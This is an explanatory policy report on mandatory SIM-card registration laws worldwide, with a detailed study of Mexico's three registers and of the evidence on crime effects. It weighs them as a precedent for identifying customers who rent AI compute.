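# Mandatory SIM-card registration as a precedent for compute customer identification

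## What are SIM registration laws, and why compare them with checks on compute customers?

A SIM registration law requires mobile operators to link every SIM card to an identified person, either before the card is activated or soon after. More than 150 countries have such a law, and most of their governments passed it to fight crime and terrorism. Some governments now want to impose a similar duty on companies that rent out computing power, especially the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI). SIM registration provides more than twenty years of experience to draw on.

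A SIM (subscriber identity module) is a small chip, or in many newer phones a piece of software called an eSIM, that holds a subscriber number and a secret key. When the phone connects, the network uses the key to confirm that the subscription is genuine, then charges calls and data to the attached account. None of this requires the subscriber's name, and anyone holding the phone can use the subscription.

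Mobile operators need a name from customers who pay monthly, since those customers run up a debt. Yongo and Theodorou (2020), in *Access to Mobile Services and Proof of Identity 2020*, written for the mobile operators' trade body, the GSMA, note that contract SIMs usually come with a fixed term and a credit check. A prepaid customer pays first, so the operator has no debt to collect and no commercial reason to ask who is paying. Ireland's communications minister opposed a registration law that a senator proposed in 2017 partly for this reason, according to the *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws* kept by Privacy International, which campaigns against such laws. Yongo and Theodorou report that 73 percent of SIMs worldwide are prepaid, and 94 percent of those in Africa.

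Registration adds a record, held outside the SIM, that links the phone number to a name, and the card works as before. Regulators call this kind of obligation know-your-customer (KYC), which means a provider must establish who its customer is and keep a record. Banks have long had to do this under anti-money-laundering rules. The state gets its information through a private company that already deals with the customer, and the company pays much of the cost.

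### One registration, step by step

Where registration is mandatory, a customer who buys a prepaid SIM at a kiosk shows the seller an identity document. This is usually a national identity card, though many countries also accept a passport, a driver's license or a voter card. Nigeria for a time accepted a letter from an employer or a village elder. The seller enters the customer's name, identity number and address and typically scans the document. According to *Access to Mobile Services and Proof of Identity 2021* (Yongo, 2021), 8 percent of the countries with a registration law also require the operator to take biometric data such as fingerprints or iris scans.

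The seller then checks the customer's identity document, and the record's reliability depends on this check. In most countries the seller, often a small independent shop, just looks at the document and the person holding it. The GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016) concedes that the shop, or the operator it sells for, can rarely detect a stolen or forged document without checking it against a government register. Where such a register exists and operators have access to it, the seller's terminal sends it the identity number, and sometimes a fingerprint, and receives a match or a refusal.

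The operator then activates the SIM and files the record. Filing sounds trivial, but an Australian government consultation in 2013 found that paper records were expensive for operators and slow for the security services to get at. (SIMs already in use when a law arrives go through the same process, and owners who miss the deadline lose service.)

Months later, the police might find the customer's number in a victim's call log. They send the operator a request, usually backed by a warrant, and receive the name of whoever registered the SIM. They still need other evidence that the same person made the call.

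### Store, share or validate

The GSMA sorts national laws by what the operator must do with the data. The country counts below come from Yongo and Theodorou and are for January 2020.

| Model | Operator's duty | Countries (of 155) | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture and store | Keep the record and release it to the government on request | 126 | Missing fields, duplicate entries, crude forgeries | Good forgeries, stolen documents |
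| Capture and share | Send records to the government without waiting for a request | 10 | As above, and one identity used at several operators, if officials compare the files | Good forgeries and stolen documents at the moment of sale |
| Capture and validate | Check the details against a state database, or against a chip on the identity card | 19 | Invented identities, details that do not match | A real person who registers for somebody else |

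Validation is spreading slowly. GSMA's *Proof-of-Identity and Access to Mobile Services* (2018) put it at 11 percent of countries, using 2017 data. Yongo put it at 13 percent in February 2021, when 80 percent still used capture and store. So in most countries with a law, the register is no more reliable than a shopkeeper's quick check of an ID card.

Biometrics alone do not change this. In 2016 Nigerian operators took a photograph and a fingerprint from every customer but had no national database to compare them with. A professional criminal with forged papers could still register under a false name, although the police would at least have a face and a print. Pakistan's first scheme, in 2008, ran on paper and proved unreliable, but from 2014 operators compared each customer's fingerprint, live, with the national identity register, so a buyer with a borrowed identity card would fail the check.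 A central register also makes it possible to count each person's SIMs, and Pakistan's Supreme Court set a limit of five. Nigeria has since told operators to re-register every SIM owner against a national identity number.

Even Pakistan's check applies only at the point of sale. The buyer can then pass the SIM to a spouse, an employee or a stranger without the operator or the state knowing. Much of this is innocent, because in many places the head of the household buys SIMs for the whole family. In a GSMA survey of seven countries, including India, Nigeria and Pakistan, Yongo found that 18 percent of SIM users had no SIM registered in their own name. Police trying to identify these users would find someone else's name, even in a perfectly accurate register.

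### How far the laws have spread

Brazil, Germany and Switzerland brought in registration requirements in 2003. Ten years later, in July 2013, the GSMA's *The Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Card Users* (2013) counted at least 80 countries, 37 of them in Africa, that had adopted registration or were actively considering it. The later counts leave out the countries that were only considering it:

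- around 90 in 2016, from the GSMA's *Mandatory ‘real name’ registration by prepaid SIM card users*;
- 147 in early 2018, again from the GSMA;
- 150 in December 2018, from a presentation by Theodorou;
- 155 in January 2020 and 157 in February 2021, from the two GSMA reports already cited.

The increase of more than fifty countries in about two years probably reflects more complete counting as well as new laws. By 2021 growth had nearly stopped because few countries were left to add. Yongo estimated that 93 percent of the world's prepaid SIMs were in countries that require proof of identity.

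The latest figure, about 160 governments, is less precise. It comes from GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs*, a page in its policy handbook. The GSMA revised the page in October 2025, but the figure is for the end of 2020, so it may just be 157 rounded up. The Philippines has since passed a law, in October 2022. Comparitech's *Which governments impose SIM-card registration laws to collect data on their citizens* lists Lithuania and Serbia among the countries that recently adopted or tightened such laws, and reports that Mauritius withdrew its requirement in December 2024. Comparitech is a site that reviews privacy software, so it is not the strongest source. No list is exact for every country. Privacy International's lists for 2021 show the Bahamas and Samoa both with and without a law. They also show Malta with one, but *19 EU countries mandate the registration of prepaid customers*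 (2025), from the regulatory research firm Cullen International, describes the Maltese rule as a pending proposal. Cullen found a registration duty in 19 of the 28 European countries it studied.

The large countries without a SIM registration law are mostly rich and English-speaking. The GSMA's handbook names the United Kingdom, the United States and the Czech Republic as governments that decided against one. Canada also considered and rejected one, and Privacy International still listed it as having none in 2021.

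The United States may not stay on that list. On April 30, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, approved a proposal to tighten phone companies' KYC duties. The FCC's *Enhancing Know Your Customer Requirements* (2026) seeks comment on identity requirements for new and renewing customers. Americans can currently buy a prepaid phone and SIM for cash without showing identification, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump's FCC Shatters Privacy as They Demand Your Government ID*. Under the proposal, they would have to give a legal name, an address, a government-issued ID and any existing phone numbers. The FCC is also asking whether companies should keep copies of the documents for at least four years after a customer leaves, and it proposes fines of $1,000 to $15,000 for each illegal call that a badly vetted customer places. The last round of comments closes on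 July 27, 2026, according to Sood's *The FCC wants to make it harder to buy burner phones* (2026).

### What registration is supposed to achieve

Governments usually give more than one reason for requiring SIM registration. When President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. signed the Philippine law, he promised that it would both give police tools to solve crimes committed with SIM cards and strongly deter people from committing them. A law could achieve one of these aims without the other.

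Deterrence means that people who expect to be traced will not offend. To show it, a government would need evidence that the targeted crimes fell after the law took effect, relative to similar places without one. It would also have to rule out displacement, in which offenders switch to another channel. The GSMA has maintained since 2013 that no published evidence links registration to a drop in crime. Its view is not neutral, because its members pay for registration and it opposes making registration mandatory, though Privacy International also relies on its country counts.

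Attribution means tracing an act to the person who did it, after the fact. A register could help with that even if it didn't reduce crime. The evidence would come from case files, which could show how often a lookup led to the right person, how often it led to a stranger, and whether investigators could have identified the person anyway through interception or location data. The British government considered roughly this question after the London bombings of July 2005. An expert group of police, intelligence agencies and phone companies concluded that compulsory registration would bring investigators no significant new benefit.

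The American proposal mainly aims to control fraud. The FCC wants to stop robocalls, automated calls that often carry scams, and it blames phone companies that do not vet the customers who place them. The relevant measures are the volume of fraudulent calls and the money lost to them, including calls that arrive from abroad or over the internet. Such a rule might work without identifying any callers, by making it slow and expensive to acquire numbers in bulk.

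The remaining aim is to give people who have no bank account a digital identity, which a verified SIM can serve as. In Pakistan, the financial and telecoms regulators agreed that a fingerprint-checked SIM would satisfy the KYC rules for a mobile wallet. Colombia used operators' registration data to find poor households for emergency payments during the COVID-19 pandemic. Uptake of such services is easy to count, but it is harder to show that registration had to be mandatory because, as the GSMA argued in 2013, people who want a mobile wallet have a reason to register anyway.

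### Renting compute

Compute here means the processing capacity of advanced AI chips in data centers. Instead of buying these chips, a company that wants to train a model can rent thousands of them by the hour from a cloud provider and run its own software on them from another country, an arrangement known as infrastructure as a service (IaaS). Governments have several reasons to want to know who the customer is. Export controls can stop a chip from being shipped to a forbidden buyer, but the same buyer may be able to rent one remotely. Hackers rent servers under false names to launch attacks. Some officials also want to know who is training the most powerful models. SIM registration is a plausible precedent because it also requires private companies that sell general-purpose digital infrastructure, nearly all of it for lawful use, to identify their customers and keep records. The two also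 seem to share a weakness, since a cloud provider can verify the company that opens an account and still not know who is using the chips. However, phone users number in the billions, while the buyers of compute at the scale that worries governments are far fewer and mostly corporate.

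## What happened in Mexico, which has legislated SIM registration three times?

Mexico has tried SIM registration three times, mainly to stop extortion and other crimes committed by phone. The legislature repealed the first law after three years, and the Supreme Court struck down the second in 2022. The third has applied since January 9, 2026, and by November operators had registered more than 100 million lines under it.

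### The 2009 register and its repeal

Mexico's first register, RENAUT (Registro Nacional de Usuarios de Telefonía Móvil), began in 2009 under President Felipe Calderón. The Interior Ministry ran the database, which linked each phone line to its owner's CURP, a personal code from the national population register. This description comes from the complaint that INAI, the data protection authority of the time, later filed to stop the second register. The complaint is set out at the start of the Supreme Court (SCJN) judgment in that case, *Acción de inconstitucionalidad 82/2021 y su acumulada 86/2021* (2022).

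Senators doubted RENAUT's data while the register was still running. According to Portal Político's *Pedirá el Senado a Blake Mora informes del Renaut*, a Senate committee asked the interior minister to report on how reliable the records were and how his ministry validated them. The case for a register seemed sound to the committee, since criminals could buy phones without leaving a record, but nobody had explained how the ministry would verify the information.

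The GSMA's 2013 white paper summarizes the Senate's six reasons for repealing the law. The first was that crime had gone up. Between 2009 and 2010, recorded extortion calls per day rose by 40 percent and kidnappings by 8 percent.

Most of the other reasons concerned the reliability of the records. Senators said it was wrong to assume that criminals would use SIMs registered to themselves or their accomplices, and they warned that a false entry could lead police to accuse someone whose identity had been stolen. Operators sold through thousands of distributors and agents, who could not always verify what customers told them. Registered users had no incentive to report a change of details, so even accurate entries went out of date. The senators also thought the law encouraged phone theft, fraudulent registration and the use of unregistered SIMs from abroad.

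The last concern was misuse of the personal data. In a lawsuit in 2021, INAI alleged that intruders had breached the RENAUT databases and that people had sold the contents, though this is INAI's claim and not a finding by the court.

### What the crime figures could show

Recorded extortion rose 40 percent, but to know the register's effect, we would also need to know how many calls there would have been without it.

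The published figure is consistent with the register having reduced extortion calls, increased them or had no effect. Suppose there were 100 calls a day in 2009 and 140 in 2010. If there would have been 160 without the register, it prevented 20 calls a day. If there would have been 140 anyway, it had no effect. If there would have been only 120, it added 20 calls a day, perhaps by creating a market for stolen phones.

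RENAUT covered the whole country at once, so there was no Mexican state without a register to use as a comparison. An analyst could have compared extortion by phone with extortion in person, but the GSMA's summary does not include that comparison. Violence in Mexico was already rising in those years, so extortion might well have increased under any phone policy. The kidnapping figure is even weaker evidence, because kidnappers may need a phone only for the ransom call.

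Another problem is that the extortion figure counts only recorded calls, so a new hotline or publicity campaign would raise it even if extortionists made no more calls than before. RENAUT also began in 2009, so that year was not a clean baseline, and 2010 was very early to look for the effects of a register that police still had to learn to use.

The Senate's complaints about the records are more damaging because they do not depend on crime trends. If agents could not verify customers' details and criminals used other people's names, a lookup would often lead police to the wrong person. The GSMA reports that registration had not helped investigations or prosecutions, but it does not say how often police consulted the register or what came of it.

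### The biometric register of 2021

On April 16, 2021, the government published a decree creating a second register, PANAUT (Padrón Nacional de Usuarios de Telefonía Móvil). R3D, a Mexican digital rights group, had urged the Senate to reject the bill, calling it largely a repeat of the failed RENAUT. But PANAUT would have collected much more data than RENAUT.

To activate a new line, a customer would have had to supply an official identity document, proof of address and biometric data. The court's plain-language summary, *Acción de Inconstitucionalidad 82/2021* (SCJN, 2025), mentions fingerprints and facial recognition. Each record would also have included the owner's nationality, the time of activation and whether the line was prepaid. Operators would have collected all this at their own expense and entered it in a database run by the Federal Telecommunications Institute (IFT), then the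 telecoms regulator. Owners of existing lines would have had two years to register them. Operators would then have cancelled any unregistered lines, with no right to reactivation or compensation.

The decree also created a legal presumption that a line belonged to the person named in the register, unless someone proved otherwise. This made the Senate's earlier worry about false accusations more serious. People could check which numbers were registered in their name and disown any they did not recognize, but a victim of identity theft would have had to think to check.

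INAI and 48 senators challenged the decree in court. The IFT also challenged it, in a separate case, even though it would have run the register.

When a law is challenged for limiting a fundamental right, Mexican judges ask in turn whether it does limit the right, whether its aim is legitimate, whether it contributes to that aim, whether an equally suitable measure would intrude less, and whether its benefit outweighs the harm. The SCJN applied this ordinary test to names, addresses and similar data. For biometrics it set a stricter test, which requires a compelling aim and the least restrictive measure possible.

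The court found the intrusion severe for several reasons. The combined data would allow precise conclusions about someone's private life. They would go straight to the state, so a police request would only move them from one public body to another. Nearly everyone would be in the register, since Mexico had 123.4 million mobile lines in early 2021, or 98 for every 100 inhabitants. The court also found no limit in the decree on how long the state could keep the data.

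PANAUT nevertheless passed the next two steps. The court accepted that fighting kidnapping and extortion was a legitimate aim. INAI argued that the register would not serve this aim, because no solid evidence showed that such registers reduce crime and earlier experience suggested they did not. The court replied that under ordinary scrutiny a measure need only contribute to its aim in some way, and that a list of line owners could plausibly help police identify offenders. So its ruling does not support the claim that SIM registration is useless.

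The register failed the necessity test because the court considered measures already in law equally suitable and less intrusive. Operators had to keep records for two years, showing who subscribed to a line, which numbers it contacted and when, where it was first active and which handset it used. In a particular case, prosecutors could ask a judge for those records or for a phone's location in real time.

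Existing powers would arguably not completely replace a register, because an operator might have a full call history for an anonymous prepaid line but no reliable name. The regulator behind the third register emphasizes this gap. But the argument did not save PANAUT. On April 26, 2022, the court announced in a press release that all the changes made by the decree were invalid (SCJN, 2022).

### The register in force since January 2026

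Critics anticipated the third attempt. *El gran hermano, riesgos de seguridad en la iniciativa de la Ley* (2025), a set of slides from the civic monitoring group Observatorio Nacional Ciudadano, described that year's telecoms bill as an attempt to bring back RENAUT or PANAUT. In December 2025 a new regulator, the Comisión Reguladora de Telecomunicaciones (CRT), unanimously approved the detailed rules.

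According to Diario Imagen's *Suspenderán líneas móviles que no tengan registro de persona o empresas* (2025), a person registers with a CURP and either a voter card or a passport, and a company registers with its tax number. Nobody may register more than ten lines. Contract customers do not need to register again.

Most people can register from their phones. Vanguardia's *Líneas telefónicas que deberán registrarse a la CURP* (2026) describes the steps. The user enters the number and CURP on the operator's site, photographs both sides of the identity document and takes a "liveness" test with the front camera, meant to confirm that a real person is present. After three failed attempts, the user must take the papers to a service center.

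The CRT has not publicly compared this register with RENAUT in detail, but its officials' statements amount to an argument that the design is different. The phone companies keep the data, as they already did for contract customers, and the state has no central database. Ricardo Castañeda, a senior CRT official, says the authorities can obtain a record only with a court order and an open criminal investigation (Pacheco, 2026, *Registro de líneas móviles alcanza el 85%*). The CRT also says that the system stores no photographs, fingerprints or other biometric data, and that the platforms delete the results of the liveness test as soon as the session ends.

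These changes respond mainly to the court's objections to PANAUT. The state no longer receives everyone's data automatically, and if the CRT's description is accurate, the most sensitive data are no longer collected. But the register still covers the whole population, and a few hundred people have filed constitutional complaints (*amparos*). As of November 10, no court had suspended the rules in response to these complaints.

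The new design does less to fix the faults the Senate found in RENAUT. Document photos and live-face checks should make it harder to register with invented details, and the ten-line cap should make it harder for one person to register SIMs in bulk. But a criminal can still use a line that somebody else registered honestly. Storing the data with the companies still leaves a security risk, and there were reports of a security incident within the register's first weeks.

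### A missed deadline and staggered suspensions

The original plan gave users until June 30, 2026, with suspensions from July 1. By April 19 operators had linked only 30.2 million lines, or 18.7 percent of the 161 million then said to be in operation, according to Expansión's *¿Puedo recuperar mi número si no lo registré a tiempo?* (2026). Norma Solano, the CRT's president, compared registration to license plates on cars, was confident people would comply, and ruled out an extension.

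The government granted one anyway. Castañeda explained that disconnecting 80 million lines in a day was "almost impossible" technically, because the commands would overload the networks, much as calls do after an earthquake (Diario Imagen, *Hasta 24 millones de líneas celulares quedarían suspendidas este mismo año*, 2026). The 80 million lines were more than half of all the lines in the country, which indicates how far behind registration was.

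The new calendar sets registration deadlines by the last digit of the phone number. Numbers ending in 0 had until August 15 and those ending in 1 until August 31, with further deadlines about every two weeks through December 31, the deadline for numbers ending in 9. Operators then have up to 72 hours to suspend any line whose owner has not registered. A suspended line can still call emergency services and receive earthquake alerts, and the owner can restore full service by registering.

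Castañeda expected the first suspensions to persuade others that the government was serious. He forecast that 14 to 24 million of the roughly 144.6 million lines would lose service by the end of the year.

Many of the lines suspended so far belonged to people who were using them. By August 20, owners had reactivated more than 2.35 million lines ending in 0, according to Vanguardia's *¿La CRT suspendió tu línea?* (2026). El Financiero's *Registro obligatorio de celulares* (2026) reports that operators suspended about 2.25 million lines ending in 3, and that owners had reactivated 1.21 million of them, or 54 percent, by October 4, just days after the deadline. The CRT expected another 1.4 million reactivations in that group, even though only about 1.03 million of those lines were still suspended.

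### Why the totals differ

In early November, Vanguardia reported 96.3 million registered lines out of 144.5 million active ones, and said this was 80.3 percent of the lines expected to register. That percentage implies that only about 120 million lines were expected to register, since 96.3 million is 67 percent of 144.5 million.

Pacheco's figures explain the difference. On November 10 the CRT counted 146.1 million lines and subtracted 26.1 million as unused, leaving 120.0 million "effective" lines. Operators had linked 101.6 million of these, and 18.4 million were outstanding. Many of the outstanding lines were not yet late, because the deadlines for numbers ending in 6 to 9 had not passed.

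The table applies both denominators from November 10 to the earlier totals, so its percentages for April differ from the CRT's own.

| Date in 2026 | Lines linked (millions) | Share of all 146.1 million lines | Share of 120.0 million "effective" lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 19 | 30.2 | 21% | 25% |
| Late July | 68 | 47% | 57% |
| October 4 | 91.9 | 63% | 77% |
| Early November | 96.3 | 66% | 80% |
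| November 10 | 101.6 | 70% | 85% |

It is reasonable to exclude unused numbers, because people throw away prepaid SIMs and a number that nobody uses does not need an owner in the register. But the exclusion matters a great deal here, because the completion rate can rise either when people register or when the CRT reclassifies a line as unused. Someone who gives up a seldom-used second phone may drop out of the statistics.

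The same choice affects how we judge the CRT's forecast. If we count the 26.1 million discarded numbers as lines that failed to register, the total has already passed the forecast's upper limit of 24 million. If we leave them out, we cannot judge the forecast until the last deadlines have passed and owners have had time to reactivate. The April total of 161 million is harder to reconcile with the later ones. Operators may have removed idle numbers, but the published figures do not show whether they did.

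### Has extortion fallen?

It is too early to say. The register had big gaps for most of 2026, and the first suspensions came only in mid-August. The first full year with the register complete will be 2027 at the earliest.

The figures from before the register will not make it easy to measure its effect on extortion. TV Azteca's *Suspenderán líneas telefónicas en México a partir de 2026* (2025) reported 5,887 registered victims of extortion in the first half of 2025. Diario Imagen reported 43,682 calls about extortion to a government hotline, but gave two different periods for that number: one began in July, when the government launched a national strategy against extortion, and the other was the year to September 2025. It also reported in one place that 72 percent of the attempts had failed, and in another that 62 percent had. It gave 30,411 failed attempts alongside the 62 percent figure,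 but that is 70 percent of the total.

Anyone who compares 2025 with 2027 will therefore face the same problems the Senate had with RENAUT. The national strategy encourages victims to call the hotline, which could increase recorded extortion, and its arrests could reduce actual extortion. Either would be easy to mistake for an effect of the register. Many extortion calls come from prisons, according to TV Azteca, so better control of phones there could also reduce extortion without any change to SIM registration.

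However, the staggered calendar may give researchers a comparison group, which RENAUT did not. The last digit of a phone number is roughly arbitrary, so before August extortionists should have used numbers ending in 0 about as often as numbers ending in 9. Of these two groups, only numbers ending in 0 faced suspension for being unregistered from mid-August to the end of December. If victims' complaints record the caller's number, analysts could check whether the share of extortion calls from numbers ending in 0 fell after August 15, then do the same for numbers ending in 1 after August 31, and so on.

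Such a test would have to allow for displacement, because an extortionist who loses a number ending in 0 can switch to one ending in 9. Complaints would then shift from one digit to another with no drop in crime, so analysts would also need to look at the total number of calls. Even a clear result would cover only the months when some unregistered lines still worked, and offenders may behave differently once none do.

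## Does evidence from other countries show that registration reduces crime?

Nobody has shown that SIM registration reduces crime. No published study appears to compare crime in places with registration and similar places without it, so registration might reduce crime somewhat, increase it or make no difference. People on both sides of the debate rely on an often-quoted sentence from the GSMA, official reviews in Britain and the European Union, police statistics, and accounts of individual cases.

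### The GSMA's sentence

In November 2013 the GSMA wrote that "there is no evidence that mandatory registration leads to a reduction in crime," and that nobody had linked the lack of a register to a greater risk of crime or terrorism. By April 2016 it had changed its wording slightly, saying it knew of no empirical evidence that registration "directly leads" to less crime. It uses the same phrase in its current policy handbook.

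The word "directly" makes the newer sentence easier to defend. A register can only reduce crime indirectly, by helping police make arrests or by making offenders fear arrest, so even a supporter of registration could agree with the sentence.

The GSMA had little evidence in 2013. Its main source was the Mexican Senate's assessment of RENAUT, which included crime figures that cannot separate the register's effect from the effects of other changes in Mexico. In a footnote, it cited a 2006 survey of prepaid phone rules in OECD countries and a paper by the economist Nicola Jentzsch.

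Jentzsch's *Implications of Mandatory Registration of Mobile Phone Users in Africa* examines how registration affected mobile phone use in 32 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 2000 to 2010. Jentzsch used a fixed-effects model, which compares each country with itself over time and so removes any permanent differences between countries. She found that registration slowed the growth of mobile phone use. The GSMA cites her paper to support its statement that evidence on crime was missing, but her estimate does not show whether registration affects crime, because she did not compare crime rates.

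The GSMA also overstated its claim within the 2013 paper. It first wrote that there was no evidence of an effect, then explained "the absence of a link" between registration and crime, as though someone had looked for a link and found none.

Registration can be expensive for the GSMA's members. After a terrorist attack in December 2014, Pakistan made SIM owners verify their identity again by fingerprint. The phone companies claimed to have spent more than $60 million on this, not counting lost business, according to the news site ProPakistani. Biometric Update's *Biometric verification system for SIM card issuance hurting sales for Pakistani telecoms* reported that the equipment cost $350 to $400 for each point of sale. It also cited an industry source who put the fees for checks against the national identity register at nearly $24.6 million over four years.

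None of this makes the GSMA's statement false. Governments hold the crime data and case files that could refute it, and a minister with a clear success would have good reason to publish it. (The police may prefer to keep their methods secret, so their silence is only weak evidence.)

In *Missed Connections*, the academic lawyer Krishnakumar reviewed the laws in force in late 2018 and similarly found that governments had offered largely anecdotal evidence for them. He also pointed out that the United States, Britain and Israel have capable security services and are frequent targets for terrorists, yet none of them required registration.

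### What the British and European reviews found

A British expert group that met after the London bombings saw no significant new benefit for investigators in registration, and thought it would make the existing voluntary schemes less effective. The group's report was confidential, but Lord West, then the minister for security and counter-terrorism, summarized it for parliament in 2007.

The group's conclusion deserves some weight because its members included the police and intelligence agencies that would have used the register. But they also included phone companies, which would have had to pay for it. The group's reasoning is still secret, so outsiders cannot check which kinds of case it considered. It was also assessing what a register would add to the call records and interception powers that British investigators already had, so police in a country without those tools might gain more.

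British police inspectors later reported on "county lines" gangs, which use dedicated phone numbers to sell drugs in smaller towns. The inspectors wrote that anonymous SIMs enable criminality and asked the Home Office to commission a review of the criminal abuse of mobile services by the end of 2020, but they had not tested whether registration would solve the problem. The civil liberties group Statewatch replied in *UK*, a commentary on the report, that the existing evidence clearly shows registration has "no direct effect" on crime. This overstates the evidence, since the main source Statewatch quotes is the GSMA's statement that evidence is lacking.

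The European Commission's review was narrower than people often suggest. In 2012 it asked member states for evidence of registration's actual or potential benefits. Cecilia Malmström, the commissioner for home affairs, then announced that there was no evidence "of any need for a common EU approach in this area," either to help criminal investigations or to keep the internal market working smoothly. The Commission had collected submissions from governments but had not conducted its own study. Its conclusion was also only about the need for a common EU approach, so a national law could still be useful.

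Later accounts state the finding more strongly. Privacy International writes that the Commission found no benefit in a single EU approach, although Malmström had said only that there was no evidence of a need for one. The Lithuanian Free Market Institute's *On Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Card Users* also attributes the GSMA's own sentence about crime to Malmström, almost word for word, although it does not appear in her statement as the GSMA quoted it. In Tanzania, The Citizen's *Crime* refers to "various studies" showing a lack of proof. Most of these articles draw on the same few sources, so they should not count as independent confirmation.

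### What a valid test would compare

There is no good evidence on whether SIM registration reduces crime, either because nobody has looked properly or because the data were too poor to reveal an effect. This doesn't show that registration has no effect, which would take a proper study that found an effect close to zero.

The table gives invented figures for reports of phone fraud per 100,000 people in two similar countries. Country A requires registration from the start of year 3, and country B never does.

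| Country | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Change from year 2 to year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with registration from year 3 | 90 | 100 | 120 | +20 |
| B, without registration | 70 | 80 | 110 | +30 |

The difference-in-differences method estimates the effect of registration by assuming that fraud reports in A would otherwise have risen by as much as they did in B. Reports in B rose by 30, so on that assumption A would have had 130 in year 3 without registration. It had 120, so the estimated effect is a reduction of 10 reports. An opponent of the law could still truthfully say that fraud in A rose by 20 percent after the law took effect.

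The comparison assumes that fraud would have followed the same trend in both countries without the law, even if it started at different levels. Fraud rose by 10 in both countries from year 1 to year 2, which gives some support to this assumption. But the assumption could still be wrong if something else changed in year 3, such as a new hotline in B that encouraged more victims to report.

Displacement could also make registration look more effective than it was. If fraudsters moved from the country with registration to the comparison country without it, fraud would rise in the comparison country and exaggerate the law's effect. If they stayed but switched from phone calls to messaging apps, phone fraud would fall while total fraud did not. A good study would therefore count fraud through every channel and track it in neighboring countries.

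With only two countries, chance could easily account for a difference of 10 reports. Suppose researchers studied forty countries and estimated that registration had no effect on fraud. If the margin of error were 30 percent in either direction, they would still know almost nothing about the effect. If it were only 2 percent, they would have good evidence that registration makes little difference.

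Such a study should be possible, because countries adopted their laws at different times over nearly two decades. Jentzsch used this kind of variation to study phone use. Crime would be harder to study, partly because countries record it differently and change how they record it. Governments also often adopt these laws after an attack or a wave of fraud, when crime may be unusually high and about to fall anyway. A simple before-and-after comparison would then make the law appear to have caused the fall.

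### Police figures from the Philippines and Hong Kong

The Philippines had about 120 million mobile users when it introduced its SIM registration law, and 95 percent of them used prepaid SIMs, according to Inquirer's *PNP*. The national police chief, Azurin, was confident that the benefits would outweigh privacy concerns. The police later announced that cybercrime had fallen by 42.9 percent after full implementation, according to Manila Bulletin's *SIM card registration works*.

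Others claimed the opposite. In September 2024 the Computer Professionals' Union, a Philippine IT group, said that cybercrime had increased since the law and complained that the government had never studied the law's implications, according to *Loopholes in SIM registration law lead to rise in cybercrimes* (2024). An editorial in the Manila Bulletin, the newspaper that carried the police figure, said that mobile phone fraud had stayed level or even increased, but gave no numbers.

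These claims could all be true, because cybercrime includes offenses that need no phone number, and text scams could have increased while other offenses fell. The police percentage also depends on which periods the police compared and whether victims were equally likely to report in both. Settling the question for text scams would require monthly counts of complaints to one agency, using one definition, from well before the law to well after it. Neither the police nor their critics appear to have produced such a series.

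Even a good data series would mainly show the effects of a weak register. One person registered a SIM with a photograph of a monkey, according to the Manila Bulletin editorial. The telecoms regulator acknowledged that the law was not a "silver bullet" but defended it as an important tool because it lets the authorities penalise crimes committed with SIMs.

Hong Kong officials reported that the average number of telephone fraud cases was 38.1 percent lower in the last quarter of 2023 than in the same quarter of 2022, according to the South China Morning Post's *Hong Kong authorities deactivate more than 1 million SIM cards*. Comparing the same quarter removes seasonal effects. But the officials credited several measures together, and without a comparison group we cannot tell how much any of them contributed or whether fraud was already falling.

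The Hong Kong authorities also described a benefit that does not depend on crime rates. Phone companies reported suspicious registrations, and police arrested people they suspected of using false details to register prepaid cards in bulk, about 60,000 in all. Without a registration requirement, buying that many cards would not have required false details, so police would have had less reason to step in before anyone used the cards for fraud.

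### Nigeria and Tanzania

Nigeria began linking every SIM to its owner's national identity number (NIN) in December 2020. In April 2022 the government ordered operators to bar outgoing calls from unlinked numbers, MyJoyOnline reported. The order affected about 73 million of the country's 198 million lines, according to SABC News. The regulator declared the linkage complete in September 2024, according to the Nigerian newspaper Leadership.

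Officials had promised that the linkage would improve security, and kidnapping is an obvious test because kidnappers usually have to contact a victim's family. After the linkage began, the newspaper Daily Trust found that kidnappers were still using phones with SIM cards to demand ransoms. In a 2024 national survey analyzed in *A nation on the edge* (Tuki, 2026), kidnapping was Nigerians' leading security concern.

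The available counts show no large fall in kidnappings. ACLED, an organization that collects data on political violence, recorded 662 kidnapping-related events in the North West region from 2019 through 2023, or about 132 a year. For only part of 2026, ACLED (2026) recorded more than 400 kidnappings in the same region. The two figures may not count the same thing, since one kidnapping-related event could involve many victims or several abductions, so we should not calculate a growth rate from them.

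The K4R Observatory, a research project on kidnapping in Nigeria, found that reported cases rose steeply and then leveled off at a high level. Its data come from the press, so it cannot fully distinguish more kidnapping from more coverage. Large attacks have continued. In November 2025, after every active SIM was supposed to have a NIN, kidnappers took more than 300 students and staff in one attack in Niger State, according to PRNigeria's *Rising Insecurity Raises Questions Over Effectiveness of Nigeria’s NIN-SIM Policy*.

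This record contradicts the strongest promise, that linking SIMs to identities would end ransom kidnapping. It cannot show whether there would have been even more kidnappings without the linkage. The policy is also hard to use against the armed gangs behind many abductions in the North West, because police who learn a kidnapper's name may still be unable to reach his camp.

Nigerian officials have given different explanations for the disappointing results. Isa Pantami, the former minister who introduced the policy, blames "lack of utilisation." He says he knows of three kidnapping investigations that used the register successfully, according to Biometric Update's *Nigeria struggles to utilize biometric SIM registration to ID criminals*. But Pantami is defending his own record. When he offered to help collect a ransom after a family's abduction, many Nigerians reminded him of what he had promised,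 according to HumAngle's *Assessing Nigeria’s Digital Battle Against Insecurity Through NIN-SIM Linkage*.

His successor, Bosun Tijani, emphasizes technical problems. In December 2025 he said that even with the linkage, security agencies have major difficulty tracking the SIMs kidnappers use, according to SaharaReporters' *Nigerian Government Admits Difficulty In Tracking SIMs Used By Kidnappers* (2025).

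If police seldom consult the register, Nigeria has not really tested what a well-used one can do. If they consult it often and still cannot find the kidnappers, the register is much less useful than its supporters hoped. Nigeria could find out which is true by publishing how many numbers from ransom calls police looked up, how many of the names were correct, and how many lookups led to an arrest. Pantami's three cases suggest that some lookups help, but we do not know how many failed.

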